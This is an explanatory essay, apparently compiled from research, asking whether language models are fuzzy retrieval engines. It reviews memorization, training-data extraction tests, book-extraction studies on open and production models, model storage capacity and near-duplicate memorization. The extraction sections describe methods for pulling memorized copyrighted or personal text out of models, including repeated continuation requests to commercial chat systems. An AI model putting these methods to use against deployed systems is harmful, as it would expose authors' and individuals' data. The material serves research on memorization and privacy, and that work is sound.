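# Are language models fuzzy retrieval engines? Memorization, training-data attribution and the prediction of motives

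## What it means to call a language model a retrieval engine

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the pieces before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People often explain them by comparing them to search engines. On this account, the model has been trained on a large part of the web, and when someone asks a question, it finds the relevant passage and returns it, perhaps altered or combined with another. More precisely, this retrieval picture is the claim that a language model produces its outputs by finding stored training text and returning it, exactly or approximately.

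The claim that a language model is a retrieval engine has three parts, some of which could be true while others are false. They concern what the model stores, how it matches a prompt to what it stores, and how many stored texts contribute to a single answer. All three depend on how a model comes to contain anything.

### How training works

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Rethinking Data Use in Large Language Models* (Min, Hajishirzi and Zettlemoyer, 2025) defines a language model as a program that takes a sequence of tokens and outputs the probability of the next one. The program computes this probability using its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Large models have more than 100 billion parameters.

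Training sets their values. The program runs over a passage and, at each position, compares its probabilities with the token that really comes next. The penalty at that position, called the loss, is

−log P(actual next token | tokens before it)

so a model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 incurs 4.6. Calculus supplies the direction in which each parameter would have to move to lower the loss. The training software nudges every parameter slightly that way and goes on to the next batch of text, for trillions of tokens in the largest runs. Researchers usually report the result as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is about as unsure as someone choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

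This long first stage is pretraining. Fine-tuning is the later, much shorter training that shapes how an assistant answers, what it refuses and what character it speaks in. Both stages change the same parameters, which developers then freeze. The finished model contains no documents and no index of documents. What remains of a training text is the small changes it made to the parameters, mixed with the changes made by every other text. For some passages, these changes add up to something that works like a stored copy, since researchers have got models to output long stretches of training text word for word.

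### Systems that do look text up

The metaphor can be compared with systems that literally retrieve. In the definition that Min and colleagues use, retrieval maps a query to a small set of documents, typically a hundred or fewer, from a collection of a million or more. Sparse methods score a document by the words it shares with the query, and the standard formula is BM25. Dense methods use a neural network to turn the query and document into lists of numbers, called vectors, and score how close the vectors are. This can match a document that has a similar meaning to the query but uses different words.

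Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built about as literal a retrieval model as one could ask for. They took a trained language model with 247 million parameters and ran it once more over its own training text, 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. At every position they saved a pair: a vector of 1,024 numbers that summarized the text so far, and the token that followed. To predict a token in a new text, their system computes the vector for the new context, finds the 1,024 saved vectors nearest to it, and lets the tokens attached to them vote, with a neighbour's weight falling off exponentially with its distance. It then mixes the vote with the model's own prediction:

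P(next token) = λ × P(neighbours' vote) + (1 − λ) × P(model alone)

On Wikipedia text a λ of 0.25 worked best, and perplexity on unseen articles fell from 18.65 to 16.12 with no further training.

Lookup helped mostly with rare material such as names, facts and near-duplicate sentences. One test passage described the yearly gatherings at Gallipoli memorials, and the training text contained almost the same sentence. The neighbours' vote gave the correct next word, "honour", a probability of 0.995, while the plain model gave it 0.025. This result fits poorly with the retrieval picture, because the plain model had trained on the sentence that the lookup found and still did not return its ending. But the model was small, and the researchers had chosen examples where lookup won by a wide margin.

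Khandelwal and colleagues also tested whether memorizing the training set in the model's parameters could replace the lookup. They trained a model without dropout, which discourages memorization by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. This model reached zero training loss, meaning it predicted every token of its training text perfectly. On unseen text it did much worse than the ordinary model, with a perplexity of 28.59 against 17.96. Mixing the two models lowered the ordinary model's perplexity by only 0.1, whereas adding the lookup lowered it by 1.9. The model was therefore a poor retrieval engine even though it had memorized its whole training set. Khandelwal and colleagues conjecture that memorizing everything makes the model worse at representing which contexts are similar, which a lookup depends on.

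Results differ on how much the matching in such systems depends on shared words. When Khandelwal and colleagues replaced their learned vectors with a plain count of short word sequences, almost all of the gain disappeared. But *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) reports the opposite tendency in Retro, a model that fetches passages while it predicts. Finding neighbours by BM25, which scores shared words, gave 13.6% lower perplexity than finding them by sentence meaning. Because shared wording can be a strong signal in systems that retrieve, it is reasonable to look for it in a model that might be retrieving.

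In the more familiar design, retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches whole documents and adds them to the model's input. Chat products that search the web before answering do something similar, and nobody disputes that this is retrieval. With all these systems, unlike an ordinary model, operators can identify the text behind an answer and can delete a text to remove its effect immediately. Min and colleagues propose keeping copyrighted text in a separate datastore because developers cannot remove a text from a conventional model after training.

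### Three versions of the claim

The claim that a language model is a retrieval engine has three versions, from strictest to loosest. In the verbatim version, the model returns exact text from its training data. In the fuzzy version, it returns near matches and splices them together. In the pattern version, it returns general patterns, such as templates, procedures and character types, and fills them in to suit the prompt.

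Hardly anyone defends the verbatim version as a general account of language models. Writers mostly use it as a contrast, as the science fiction writer Ted Chiang does in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023). He writes that if ChatGPT quoted web pages word for word, we would regard it as a slightly better search engine. Because it rephrases them, he argues, it resembles a student putting ideas in her own words, which creates an illusion of understanding.

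Chiang himself holds the fuzzy version of this view. He asks the reader to imagine compressing the whole web onto a server with one per cent of the necessary space. Exact copies will not fit, so the compression program keeps statistical regularities and reconstructs the gist on request, as a JPEG file reconstructs a photograph. He explains fabricated answers as compression errors, like those of a Xerox copier that saved space by storing one label for three similar-looking ones. Its copy of a floor plan was sharp but gave the area of all three rooms as 14.13 square metres, when two had other sizes. He explains responses to mixed requests, such as describing the loss of a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, as interpolation, which means computing a point between two known ones.

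Chiang's essay also contains most of what is needed to reply to it. He describes the Hutter Prize, which rewards people for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia without loss, on the reasoning that the best way to compress a million sums is to work out arithmetic and store a calculator. A good enough compressor might therefore have to contain principles as well as text. Chiang responds that GPT-3 almost always added two-digit numbers correctly but got only ten per cent right at five digits, apparently because it did not carry the 1. He grants that most of the correct sums appeared nowhere on the web, so simple copying does not explain even these results. The arithmetic of a 2020 model is now weak evidence about language models in general. Chiang does say he would give up the analogy if models started producing text as good as the text they were trained on.

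Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who works on automated planning, calls what language models do "approximate retrieval" in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). Databases index data and retrieve it exactly, whereas language models rebuild a completion word by word from probabilities. He says the models mix and match, and have almost as much trouble as people do with memorizing exactly. As evidence, he cites tests on Blocks World, a classic planning exercise about stacking blocks in a required order, in which GPT-4 produced correct plans about 30% of the time. When his group changed the names of the actions and objects but not the logic, GPT-4's performance collapsed, while ordinary planning software had no trouble.

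The name-swapping test is a good one because renaming the blocks should not affect a system that works from the logic of a problem. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) has since repeated the argument, though it adds that the verdict changes if reasoning just means breaking a problem down, applying rules and reaching the right conclusion. Kambhampati's broader thesis is harder to test. Every language model can be described as rebuilding text word by word from probabilities, whatever goes on inside it. And if fine-tuning on planning problems makes a model plan better, he says the training has merely turned planning into retrieval from memory. On that view, better scores on the kinds of problem a model has trained on could never count against his thesis, but success on disguised problems could.

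François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, holds the pattern version of this view. His *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023) starts from word2vec, a 2013 system that represented words as vectors. Its developers at Google noticed that subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a result near "queen", though they had not trained the system to do this. Chollet suggests that a modern language model contains millions of far more complicated operations of this sort, which he calls vector programs. In the prompt "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the words "rewrite" and "in the style of" act as the key that selects a program, and Shakespeare and the poem are its inputs. He compares the model to a database, but a continuous one, so a prompt can land between stored items and return things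 nobody put in, some of them nonsense. The model also stores programs as well as facts, perhaps mainly programs. He offers this as one mental model among several.

A year later Chollet narrowed this claim. OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out many intermediate steps before answering, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI within the test's cost limit, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet wrote that a system which memorizes, fetches and applies programs cannot adapt to novelty, and that o3 had overcome this limit by combining its programs into new ones while working on a task. He said he was speculating about the mechanism, and OpenAI had trained o3 on part of the public puzzle set. Still, the leading advocate of the stored-program view now says that newer systems do more than fetch programs. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and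 colleagues (2026) call the refinement loop, in which a system improves a candidate program step by step for a single task, the defining theme of work in 2025.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes the most recent and broadest case in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, a talk given in March 2026. He argues that generative AI is "information retrieval and synthesis" and that it works by formula. According to further slides reproduced in a repost by the economist Brad DeLong, models memorize some text but cannot memorize everything, and they produce things they could never have memorized. They can do this because they have learned formulas, along with tropes, stereotypes, templates, conventions and genres. Shalizi does not mean this as an insult, since oral epics, scientific papers and story plots are formulaic too, and following a tradition saves people from thinking everything out for themselves.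 On this view, language models mechanize tradition, or at least the part of it that is online. The talk extends an argument from his blog post *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), which follows the psychologist Alison Gopnik in treating such models as cultural technologies.

Shalizi bases the retrieval half of his claim on influence functions, a method for estimating how much each training text contributed to a given output. Other researchers read the same results as evidence that models generalize. The synthesis half of his claim also matters, since a system that fills in a formula to produce a sentence nobody has written does something no library catalogue does. DeLong's additions to the slides lean further towards the fuzzy version. He describes a model as constantly re-estimating which region of its training text is closest to the conversation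 and jumping between regions, so that apparent reasoning is a series of switches between different human conversations. He offers no experiment for this, but it is a definite claim about splicing, and evidence about the number and kind of sources behind an output should help test it.

### The objection from nonsense words

Gary Lupyan, a psychologist, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, of Google, think that all such comparisons understate what the models can do. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026), they replaced most or all of the content words in ordinary passages with invented ones, keeping the word order, the small grammatical words and endings such as -ed and -ing. They then asked models to translate the result into English. In a passage from an unpublished story, which no search engine could look up, a model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare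 chair", where the original had "a second chair".

To rule out memorization, the researchers used texts newer than the models' training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro reconstructed a disguised sports story, tested on the day it was published, as a story about American football, with the original's 88 receptions for 884 yards and one-year deal for $12 million. The disguised text still contained these numbers, which presumably revealed the sport. But the model changed the Steelers and Dolphins to the Giants and Eagles, and "seven years of relative mediocrity" to "earlier seasons of steady growth", which is nearly the reverse. It had recovered what such a story usually contains and filled the gaps with typical details. Similarly, a Reddit post about whether a kind of Dutch bacon is safe to eat raw came back as a question about MSG in the United States. When the researchers restored the single word "Netherlands",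 it came back as a question about Dutch smoked beef.

These results are strong evidence against the verbatim version and fairly strong evidence against the fuzzy one, because there was no near match in wording to find. They fit the pattern version well. Chollet could call the football story a stored program run on new inputs, and Shalizi could call it a formula. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas use the word "pattern" in their title and would not object to it, but they deny that pattern matching is a lesser thing than intelligence, since they think human thinking consists largely of it. They reply to Chiang that the models have learned how to sharpen a blurred text, which takes more than having a blurred copy. Some of this dispute is about terminology. The evidence is also limited, because the paper presents chosen examples and promises the full results later.

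This work and Kambhampati's also seem to conflict. Renaming things ruined GPT-4's plans, but Gemini's translations remained recognizable after nearly everything was renamed. The models are of different generations, which may fully explain the difference. But the tasks also tolerate errors differently. A translation can be impressive when only half right, while a single illegal move makes a plan fail, so a system that relies on patterns would do well at tasks like translation and badly at tasks like planning.

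Further evidence that language models retrieve patterns comes from prompts that contain a few worked examples. Min and colleagues replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones, and performance barely dropped across 12 models. The format, the kind of text and the range of possible answers did matter. The models seem to have used the examples to identify a task they had already learned in pretraining.

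### What each version predicts

None of these writers sets out a full list of predictions, but the three versions imply different ones.

| | Verbatim version | Fuzzy version | Pattern version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between output and source | Long identical runs | High, with some words changed; keyword search finds the source | Often low; output and source share a structure, a procedure or a role |
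| Number of sources per output | One text, or copies of it | A few, each traceable to part of the output | Many, each with a small effect |
| Transfer across languages | None | Weak, mostly through names, numbers and translated passages | Strong, where the pattern does not depend on the language |
| Success where no answer exists in the training text | None | Only close to an existing answer, and worse with distance | Good where a known procedure fits, poor where the task needs a new one |
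| Effect of removing a source | The output disappears, unless copies remain | The output gets worse or shifts to the next nearest text | Almost none for one text; a large effect for a whole class of texts |

A defender of the fuzzy version could soften the predictions in its column by arguing that dense retrieval matches by meaning, so a model might find near matches that share few words with the prompt or are in another language. The rows on overlap and languages would then be weak evidence either way, and we would have to judge by the number of sources and the effect of removal. One version also need not fit everything that a model does. In the same paper as the football story, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas blanked out nearly every word in the first stanza of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", and models still matched what remained to the poem. That looks like retrieval of a particular famous text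 by its grammar alone.

The answer matters for predicting what models will do, because a search engine has no motives. If a search about death returns a scene from a novel in which a computer begs not to be switched off, nobody concludes that the search engine is afraid. On the retrieval picture, a model's talk of survival or power seems to be the same kind of event, and asking about its motives seems to be a mistake. A motive here means a disposition to bring about some outcome, and the disposition must persist when wording, language and circumstances change. Stating a want is not enough. Chiang recommends the compression view partly as a corrective to anthropomorphism, and Chollet ends his essay by telling readers not to anthropomorphize. In a 2023 remark reproduced on *Simon Willison's Weblog*, Chollet also draws the policy conclusion that limiting the size of models makes no more sense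 than limiting the size of databases. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas object to the form of the inference. They write that likening a model to Wikipedia turns the claim that it thinks into a category error, but that language models can diagnose patients and Wikipedia cannot. The inference from "search engine" to "no motives" looks safest on the verbatim version and much less secure on the pattern version, because the patterns a model has learned may include characters who pursue goals.

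## How much training text models copy, exactly and inexactly

Exact copying certainly happens, and it is the easiest part of the retrieval view to check because it leaves long runs of identical words. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* recounts that when The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, it attached a 127-page exhibit in which GPT-4 reproduced large parts of Times articles when given their opening sentences. But the Times chose these examples to support its lawsuit, so they may not be typical. Whether copying explains much of what models write depends on how common it is and which texts it affects.

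### The extraction test

Researchers usually measure memorization by extraction, which means getting a model to output text it was trained on. They take 100 consecutive tokens from the training data, prompt the model with the first 50, and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. The classic test uses greedy decoding, which always selects the token with the highest predicted probability, so each prompt has only one continuation. Fifty tokens are between 25 and 38 words, depending on the text and the tokenizer.

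*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain a k-token string p followed directly by s, and the model outputs s when prompted with p. Suppose the training data include "My phone number is 555-6789". If "555-6789" is also the model's most likely continuation of "My phone number is", the number is extractable with four words of context.

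The tester already has half of the passage, which few ordinary users do. The test measures what a model can reproduce under favourable conditions, and gives little indication of how often it copies in normal use. These conditions greatly affect how much memorization researchers find. Earlier researchers sampled freely from GPT-2, checked the results by hand, and found only 600 memorized examples from 40 gigabytes of training text. Carlini and colleagues instead prompted the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J with its own training text, and showed that it had memorized at least 1% of the Pile, its 825-gigabyte training set.

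Their main results are three log-linear relationships in the GPT-Neo family of models, which were also trained on the Pile. That is, whenever one of the three factors grows by a given multiple, the extractable share rises by roughly the same number of percentage points.

The first factor is model size. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the extractable share by 19 percentage points, an almost perfectly log-linear relationship. To test whether larger models were simply better at guessing how a passage continues, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. GPT-Neo must therefore have completed most of its passages because it had trained on them.

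Duplication has a similar effect. Carlini and colleagues sorted passages by how often they occurred in the Pile, from twice to about 900 times, and found that the extractable share rose steadily with the number of occurrences. The models did reproduce some passages that occurred only a few times, but rarely.

Models also reproduce more training text when the prompt is longer. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the test passages with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. Both results come from the same model, so the additional passages, about a third of the total, were already in it but came out only when the prompt was long enough. Carlini and colleagues call this the discoverability phenomenon.

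These percentages come from a sample that the researchers had to fill with heavily repeated passages to see the effect of duplication. Such passages are rare in the Pile as a whole, so the percentages are not rates for ordinary training text. The trends are more reliable than the percentages themselves. They also do not depend on counting only exact copies. The survey *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) reports that Ippolito and colleagues found a similar effect of model size when they counted approximate copies.

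### Whole books

An average over many passages can hide a few works that a model has memorized. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore tested 200 books individually on 14 models with public parameters. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used for training. The researchers slid the 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, producing about 27,000 overlapping tests for *The Great Gatsby*.

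They also replaced the yes-or-no outcome with a probability. In normal use, software picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different continuations. The chance of getting one exact continuation is the product of the chances of its tokens:

P(50 tokens | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(token 50 | prompt, tokens 1–49)

Such products shrink quickly. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 0.9, the whole passage comes out only 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They then work out how much of the book lies inside extracted passages. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at three stricter thresholds, the shares were:

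| Model | Probability of 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

The researchers recovered nearly all of this book from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, by prompting it with the first few words of the first chapter. The model had also memorized almost all of Orwell's *1984*.

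These books are exceptions. On random passages from Books3, the model's success rate was only about 0.6%, and for most of the 200 books less than 2% of the text was extractable. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta, the figure was under 0.4% in all the models. The largest model did not always have the most extractable text from a given book. At the 50% threshold, slightly more of *Sandman Slim* was extractable from the much smaller Pythia 12B than from Llama 3.1 70B, though both figures are tiny.

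To check whether these matches were due to chance, Cooper and colleagues ran the same procedure on text that the models could not have memorized. In a novel published in 2025, after Llama's training data ended, the only text they could extract was the copyright notice and some popular quotations. Every other passage had a probability below 10⁻¹³ per cent. They also tested Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books. It completed only four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including lines from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama that the book quotes. Phi 4 had presumably learned them from other copies on the web. These results suggest that chance is a very unlikely explanation when a model assigns high probability to a long and unusual passage.

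Commercial systems are harder to test, because outsiders cannot see the probabilities and chat models tend to answer a passage instead of continuing it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such systems in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book, asked for the continuation, and kept asking for more. They counted a passage as extracted only if it matched the book almost exactly and in order for at least 100 words. Two of the four systems complied with the plain request. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Grok 3 returned 70.3%. These results come from single runs under different settings, so they cannot be used to rank the systems.

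Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized. A model may hold more of a book than a low figure suggests, because the system may refuse to continue the text or a filter may cut off its output. But a model that returns three quarters of a novel from its opening lines has stored most of that novel in some form.

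The verbatim version is therefore true of some texts but false as a general account, as most of its critics assumed. The extraction results also show how unevenly models copy. Cooper and colleagues suspected that models would memorize popular books most because other sources repeat their text, and the relationship between duplication and extraction makes that plausible. But they say researchers do not fully understand why models memorize some texts and not others.

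### How much text a model has room for

Extraction gives only a lower limit on memorization, because a model that reproduces one novel might also contain thousands of others that nobody has found the right prompt for. An upper limit has to come from another source, most obviously the model's storage capacity.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, define memorization through compression. A model has memorized a text to the extent that someone who has the model can write the text down in fewer bits:

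bits memorized = H(text) − H(text | model)

Here H(text) is the length of the shortest description of the text without the model, and H(text | model) is the length with it. They estimate the second term as −log₂ P(text), where P(text) is the probability the model assigns to the text. The better the model predicts the text, the fewer bits the description needs.

With ordinary prose, this quantity reflects both what a model has memorized and what it can work out. A model that gives the correct 31-digit value of 2¹⁰⁰, for example, may have done either. Morris and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by training models on random tokens, which leave nothing to learn except the sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704 bits.

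They trained small models, of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on larger and larger sets of these sequences. Each model memorized everything until it reached a ceiling, after which more data did not increase the total it memorized. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Across models, the ceiling was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision did not go toward storing the sequences.

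Other methods give different estimates of bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2, based on invented facts, and treats 2 to 4 as the plausible range. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels in a test modelled on that of Morris and colleagues and got only 0.78. The number evidently depends on the architecture, the training and the kind of data, and nobody has measured it directly in a model of commercial size.

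Even so, a rough calculation is useful. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter its capacity is

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

They put the training text at around 7 terabytes, which looks too low because it is less than half a byte per token. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) examined SlimPajama, a public training set whose 627 billion tokens take up 895 gigabytes compressed. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would fill about 21 terabytes. Depending on which size is right, the model's capacity is between one two-thousandth and one six-thousandth of its training text. The capacity would be 2 gigabytes at 2 bits per parameter and about 0.8 gigabytes at 0.78 bits, which are even smaller fractions of the text.

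A gap of this size rules out a model that stores all of its training text. It also makes a blurred copy less plausible. Spread evenly over 15 trillion tokens, 28.8 billion bits comes to one bit for about every 520 tokens, or roughly one bit per page, which is too little to hold the page's gist. Chiang's imaginary server had one per cent of the space it needed, at least twenty times the share available here. His compressor saves space by keeping regularities, and that part of his account still holds. But at this ratio nearly everything the model keeps has to be common to a great many pages, which makes the fuzzy version similar to the pattern version.

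Despite the gap, a model could have enough space to store thousands of books exactly. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, so 3.6 gigabytes would hold some 13,000 books of that length without compression. By the same arithmetic, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold over 100,000. The real numbers are smaller because the same parameters must also encode grammar, facts and everything else the model has learned.

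The training text that a tester can extract may, uncompressed, be larger than the model's capacity, because a passage that occurs hundreds of times in the training data needs storing only once, and a predictable passage takes few bits to store. One per cent of the Pile is about 8 gigabytes, while GPT-J's 6 billion parameters would hold only 2.7 gigabytes at 3.6 bits each. The comparison suggests that much of what Carlini and colleagues extracted from GPT-J was repetitive.

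Morris and colleagues then trained on real web text, after removing every repeated 64-token sequence. When the training set was small, the models could complete all of it from 32-token prompts. When the training set exceeded the models' capacity, they memorized less of each sequence and began to predict unseen text better. Morris and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that a model without room for individual sequences has to share information between them, and this sharing lets it generalize. With the largest training sets, the models completed sequences they had trained on at almost exactly the same rate as sequences they had never seen.

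The Harry Potter results show more copying than that last finding, which on its own would suggest that large models hardly copy at all. Repetition probably accounts for most of the difference, because Morris and colleagues removed duplicates, whereas famous books occur on the web in many copies, extracts and quotations. Their result is probably the better guide for a text that appears once among trillions of tokens, and the book tests for a famous one.

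### Near-copies in the training text

Repetitions on the web are hard to count because most are inexact. For example, news agencies' stories reappear with new headlines, and licences with new dates. Shilov and colleagues asked how much these fuzzy duplicates contribute to memorization compared with exact ones.

The researchers wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens, called canaries, and inserted some of them, each with several altered versions, into the data for a further round of pretraining. They then tested how well the model's probabilities separated the inserted canaries from similar ones they had held back. This test, called membership inference, can detect memorization too weak for the text to be extracted. They repeated the experiment with exact copies so that they could express the effect of one altered version as a fraction of the effect of one exact copy. A value of 1 means the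 altered version had the same effect as an exact copy, and 0 means it had no effect.

The results for GPT-Neo 1.3B, one of the four models they tested, show which alterations matter:

| Alteration to the 100-token passage | Effect relative to an exact copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted after every 20 | 0.70 |
| 10 tokens replaced by plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
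| 10 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| Chunks shuffled so that 10% of token pairs change order | 0.53 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase written by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase written by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

A lightly altered copy can therefore contribute up to about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, and two copies with a tenth of their tokens changed contribute more than one exact copy. The other three models, from Google, Microsoft and Meta, gave similar figures for replaced tokens. Shilov and colleagues call this mosaic memory, because the model builds a passage from overlapping fragments of different texts.

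The paraphrases are the most informative rows for the retrieval picture. They keep the meaning and change the words, yet contribute less than a passage with 15 tokens replaced at random, which scored 0.43 and made much less sense. Among the paraphrases, GPT-4o's kept the most four-token runs from the original and had the largest effect, while Llama 3 8B's kept the fewest and had the smallest. Memorization of a particular passage seems to depend mostly on shared wording.

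These experiments give little support to the claim that a model matches texts by meaning, at least for memorized passages. They don't show whether a model combines texts by meaning when it does other things, such as recalling a fact. The models were also small, with at most a few billion parameters, and the researchers added the canaries after the original pretraining. The researchers say that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

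Fuzzy duplicates are also very common. Shilov and colleagues took 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, searched 5% of the data for near matches, and scaled up the counts. They estimated that each sequence had about 4,000 near matches within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. If each of the 4,000 closest contributed 0.6 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, together they would contribute as much as 2,400 exact copies, more than the 1,000 or so actual ones. One typical source is a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes, which repeat a template with a different name and a few different details. SlimPajama's makers had already removed near-identical documents, but this left repeated passages inside documents that otherwise differed.

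Matthieu Meeus, one of the researchers, says in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026) that developers had assumed they could prevent memorization by removing exact copies. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) reports that almost 30% of duplicated sequences in the Pile have at least one further version with four or fewer tokens changed, and that one in ten has as many of these fuzzy duplicates as exact ones. A passage that Carlini and colleagues counted as occurring 50 times may therefore have affected the model as much as 80 or 90 occurrences would.

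A model that merges thousands of variants into one strong trace differs from a library, which would store each variant separately. Often no single document is the source of a memorized passage. In this respect, mosaic memory fits neither the verbatim version of the retrieval view nor a fuzzy version with only a few sources.

### Passages removed from the training text

If a model reproduces a passage because it has stored it, removing the passage from the training data and retraining should stop the copying. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with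 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 passages. The researchers deleted every exact occurrence of these 50-token passages and trained a new model on the rest.

The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word. The share was similar across model sizes.

Liu and colleagues then searched the original training data for text similar to a random sample of these passages, which they sampled because the search took a lot of computation. For every passage in the sample, they found near-duplicates that the filter had missed because they differed by a few characters. They then tried stricter filters, the strictest of which deleted any training text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target passage. After retraining with that filter, the model completed only about 1% of the targets. As the filters got stricter, the passages that models could still complete were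 increasingly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, and fewer were famous quotations. The researchers report no case in which a model produced a removed passage through what they would call creative generalization.

These results support the fuzzy version. When Liu and colleagues removed the source, the next nearest text was often close enough for a model to produce the same 25 tokens. When they removed the neighbours too, almost none of the passages were reproduced. But they tested only passages that a model had already reproduced word for word, so the experiment does not show that the rest of a model's output also depends on similar wording elsewhere in the data.

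*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) set up a replication with OLMo-2-1B, an open model with public training data. The passages that the model completed word for word were often software licences and other boilerplate. Such texts have thousands of near-copies almost by definition, so deleting one exact version from the training data would make little difference.

Liu and colleagues then produced the effect on purpose. They took texts too recent for the models to have seen, including an excerpt from a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and fine-tuned models only on damaged versions, up to 2,000 for each text. In some versions they replaced much of the original with random tokens, and in others they switched random letters between capitals and lower case. No version contained a long intact run of the original. After training on versions in which half the tokens were noise, even a model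 with 0.5 billion parameters could write out one of the originals exactly. Cutting the text into short chunks surrounded by random tokens worked much less well.

Controls on output have a similar weakness, because a filter that blocks exact matches with the training data misses copies with small differences in wording. Ippolito and colleagues found that models often produce such near-duplicates, according to the 2024 paper by Shilov and colleagues.

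### Searching the training text for a model's output

Extraction tests check whether a model will complete a known passage. To measure how much of a model's ordinary output is copied, researchers must instead search the training data for that output.

The main obstacle to measuring copying is the size of the training data. For exact matches, researchers use a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in a text, which lets software find any string without reading the whole collection. Carlini and colleagues used one to count duplicates. In a side experiment, they checked whether a model's continuation appeared anywhere in the Pile, not only after the passage used as the prompt, and found considerably more copying. A model can be prompted with one passage and continue with another it has memorized, which the standard test does not count as copying. But the search took so much computing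 that they did not use it for their other experiments.

Finding near matches takes even more computation, because software has to allow for changed words at any position. Shilov and colleagues (2024) describe an efficient method by Peng and colleagues, who found near-duplicates in the training data for a notable proportion of the sequences that GPT-2 and GPT-Neo generated. Those models are old and small by present standards. Outsiders cannot run this search for most commercial systems, because the developers do not publish their training data. Researchers can only compare those systems' outputs with a substitute collection of web text, as Nasr and colleagues did when they checked ChatGPT's output for exact runs of at least 50 tokens. This can confirm a copy, but a passage without a match may still be copied from training data missing from the substitute.

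Any percentage from such a search depends on how many consecutive words count as a match. Matches of four or five words are common even in human writing, because people constantly reuse phrases. Longer matches are better evidence of copying, but requiring them misses text copied with small changes. A figure for the share of "copied" output therefore means little without the match length and, ideally, the same figure for human writing.

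### What a match is evidence of

A long, distinctive match shows that a model has stored a passage, and Cooper and colleagues' controls make this hard to dispute. The match is weaker evidence of lookup, because storing a text and finding it are different operations. Khandelwal and colleagues' experiment had already suggested this, since their model that had memorized its whole training set gave almost none of the benefit of a real lookup. An ordinary model produces a memorized sentence the same way it produces any other, except that the right token is very probable at each step.

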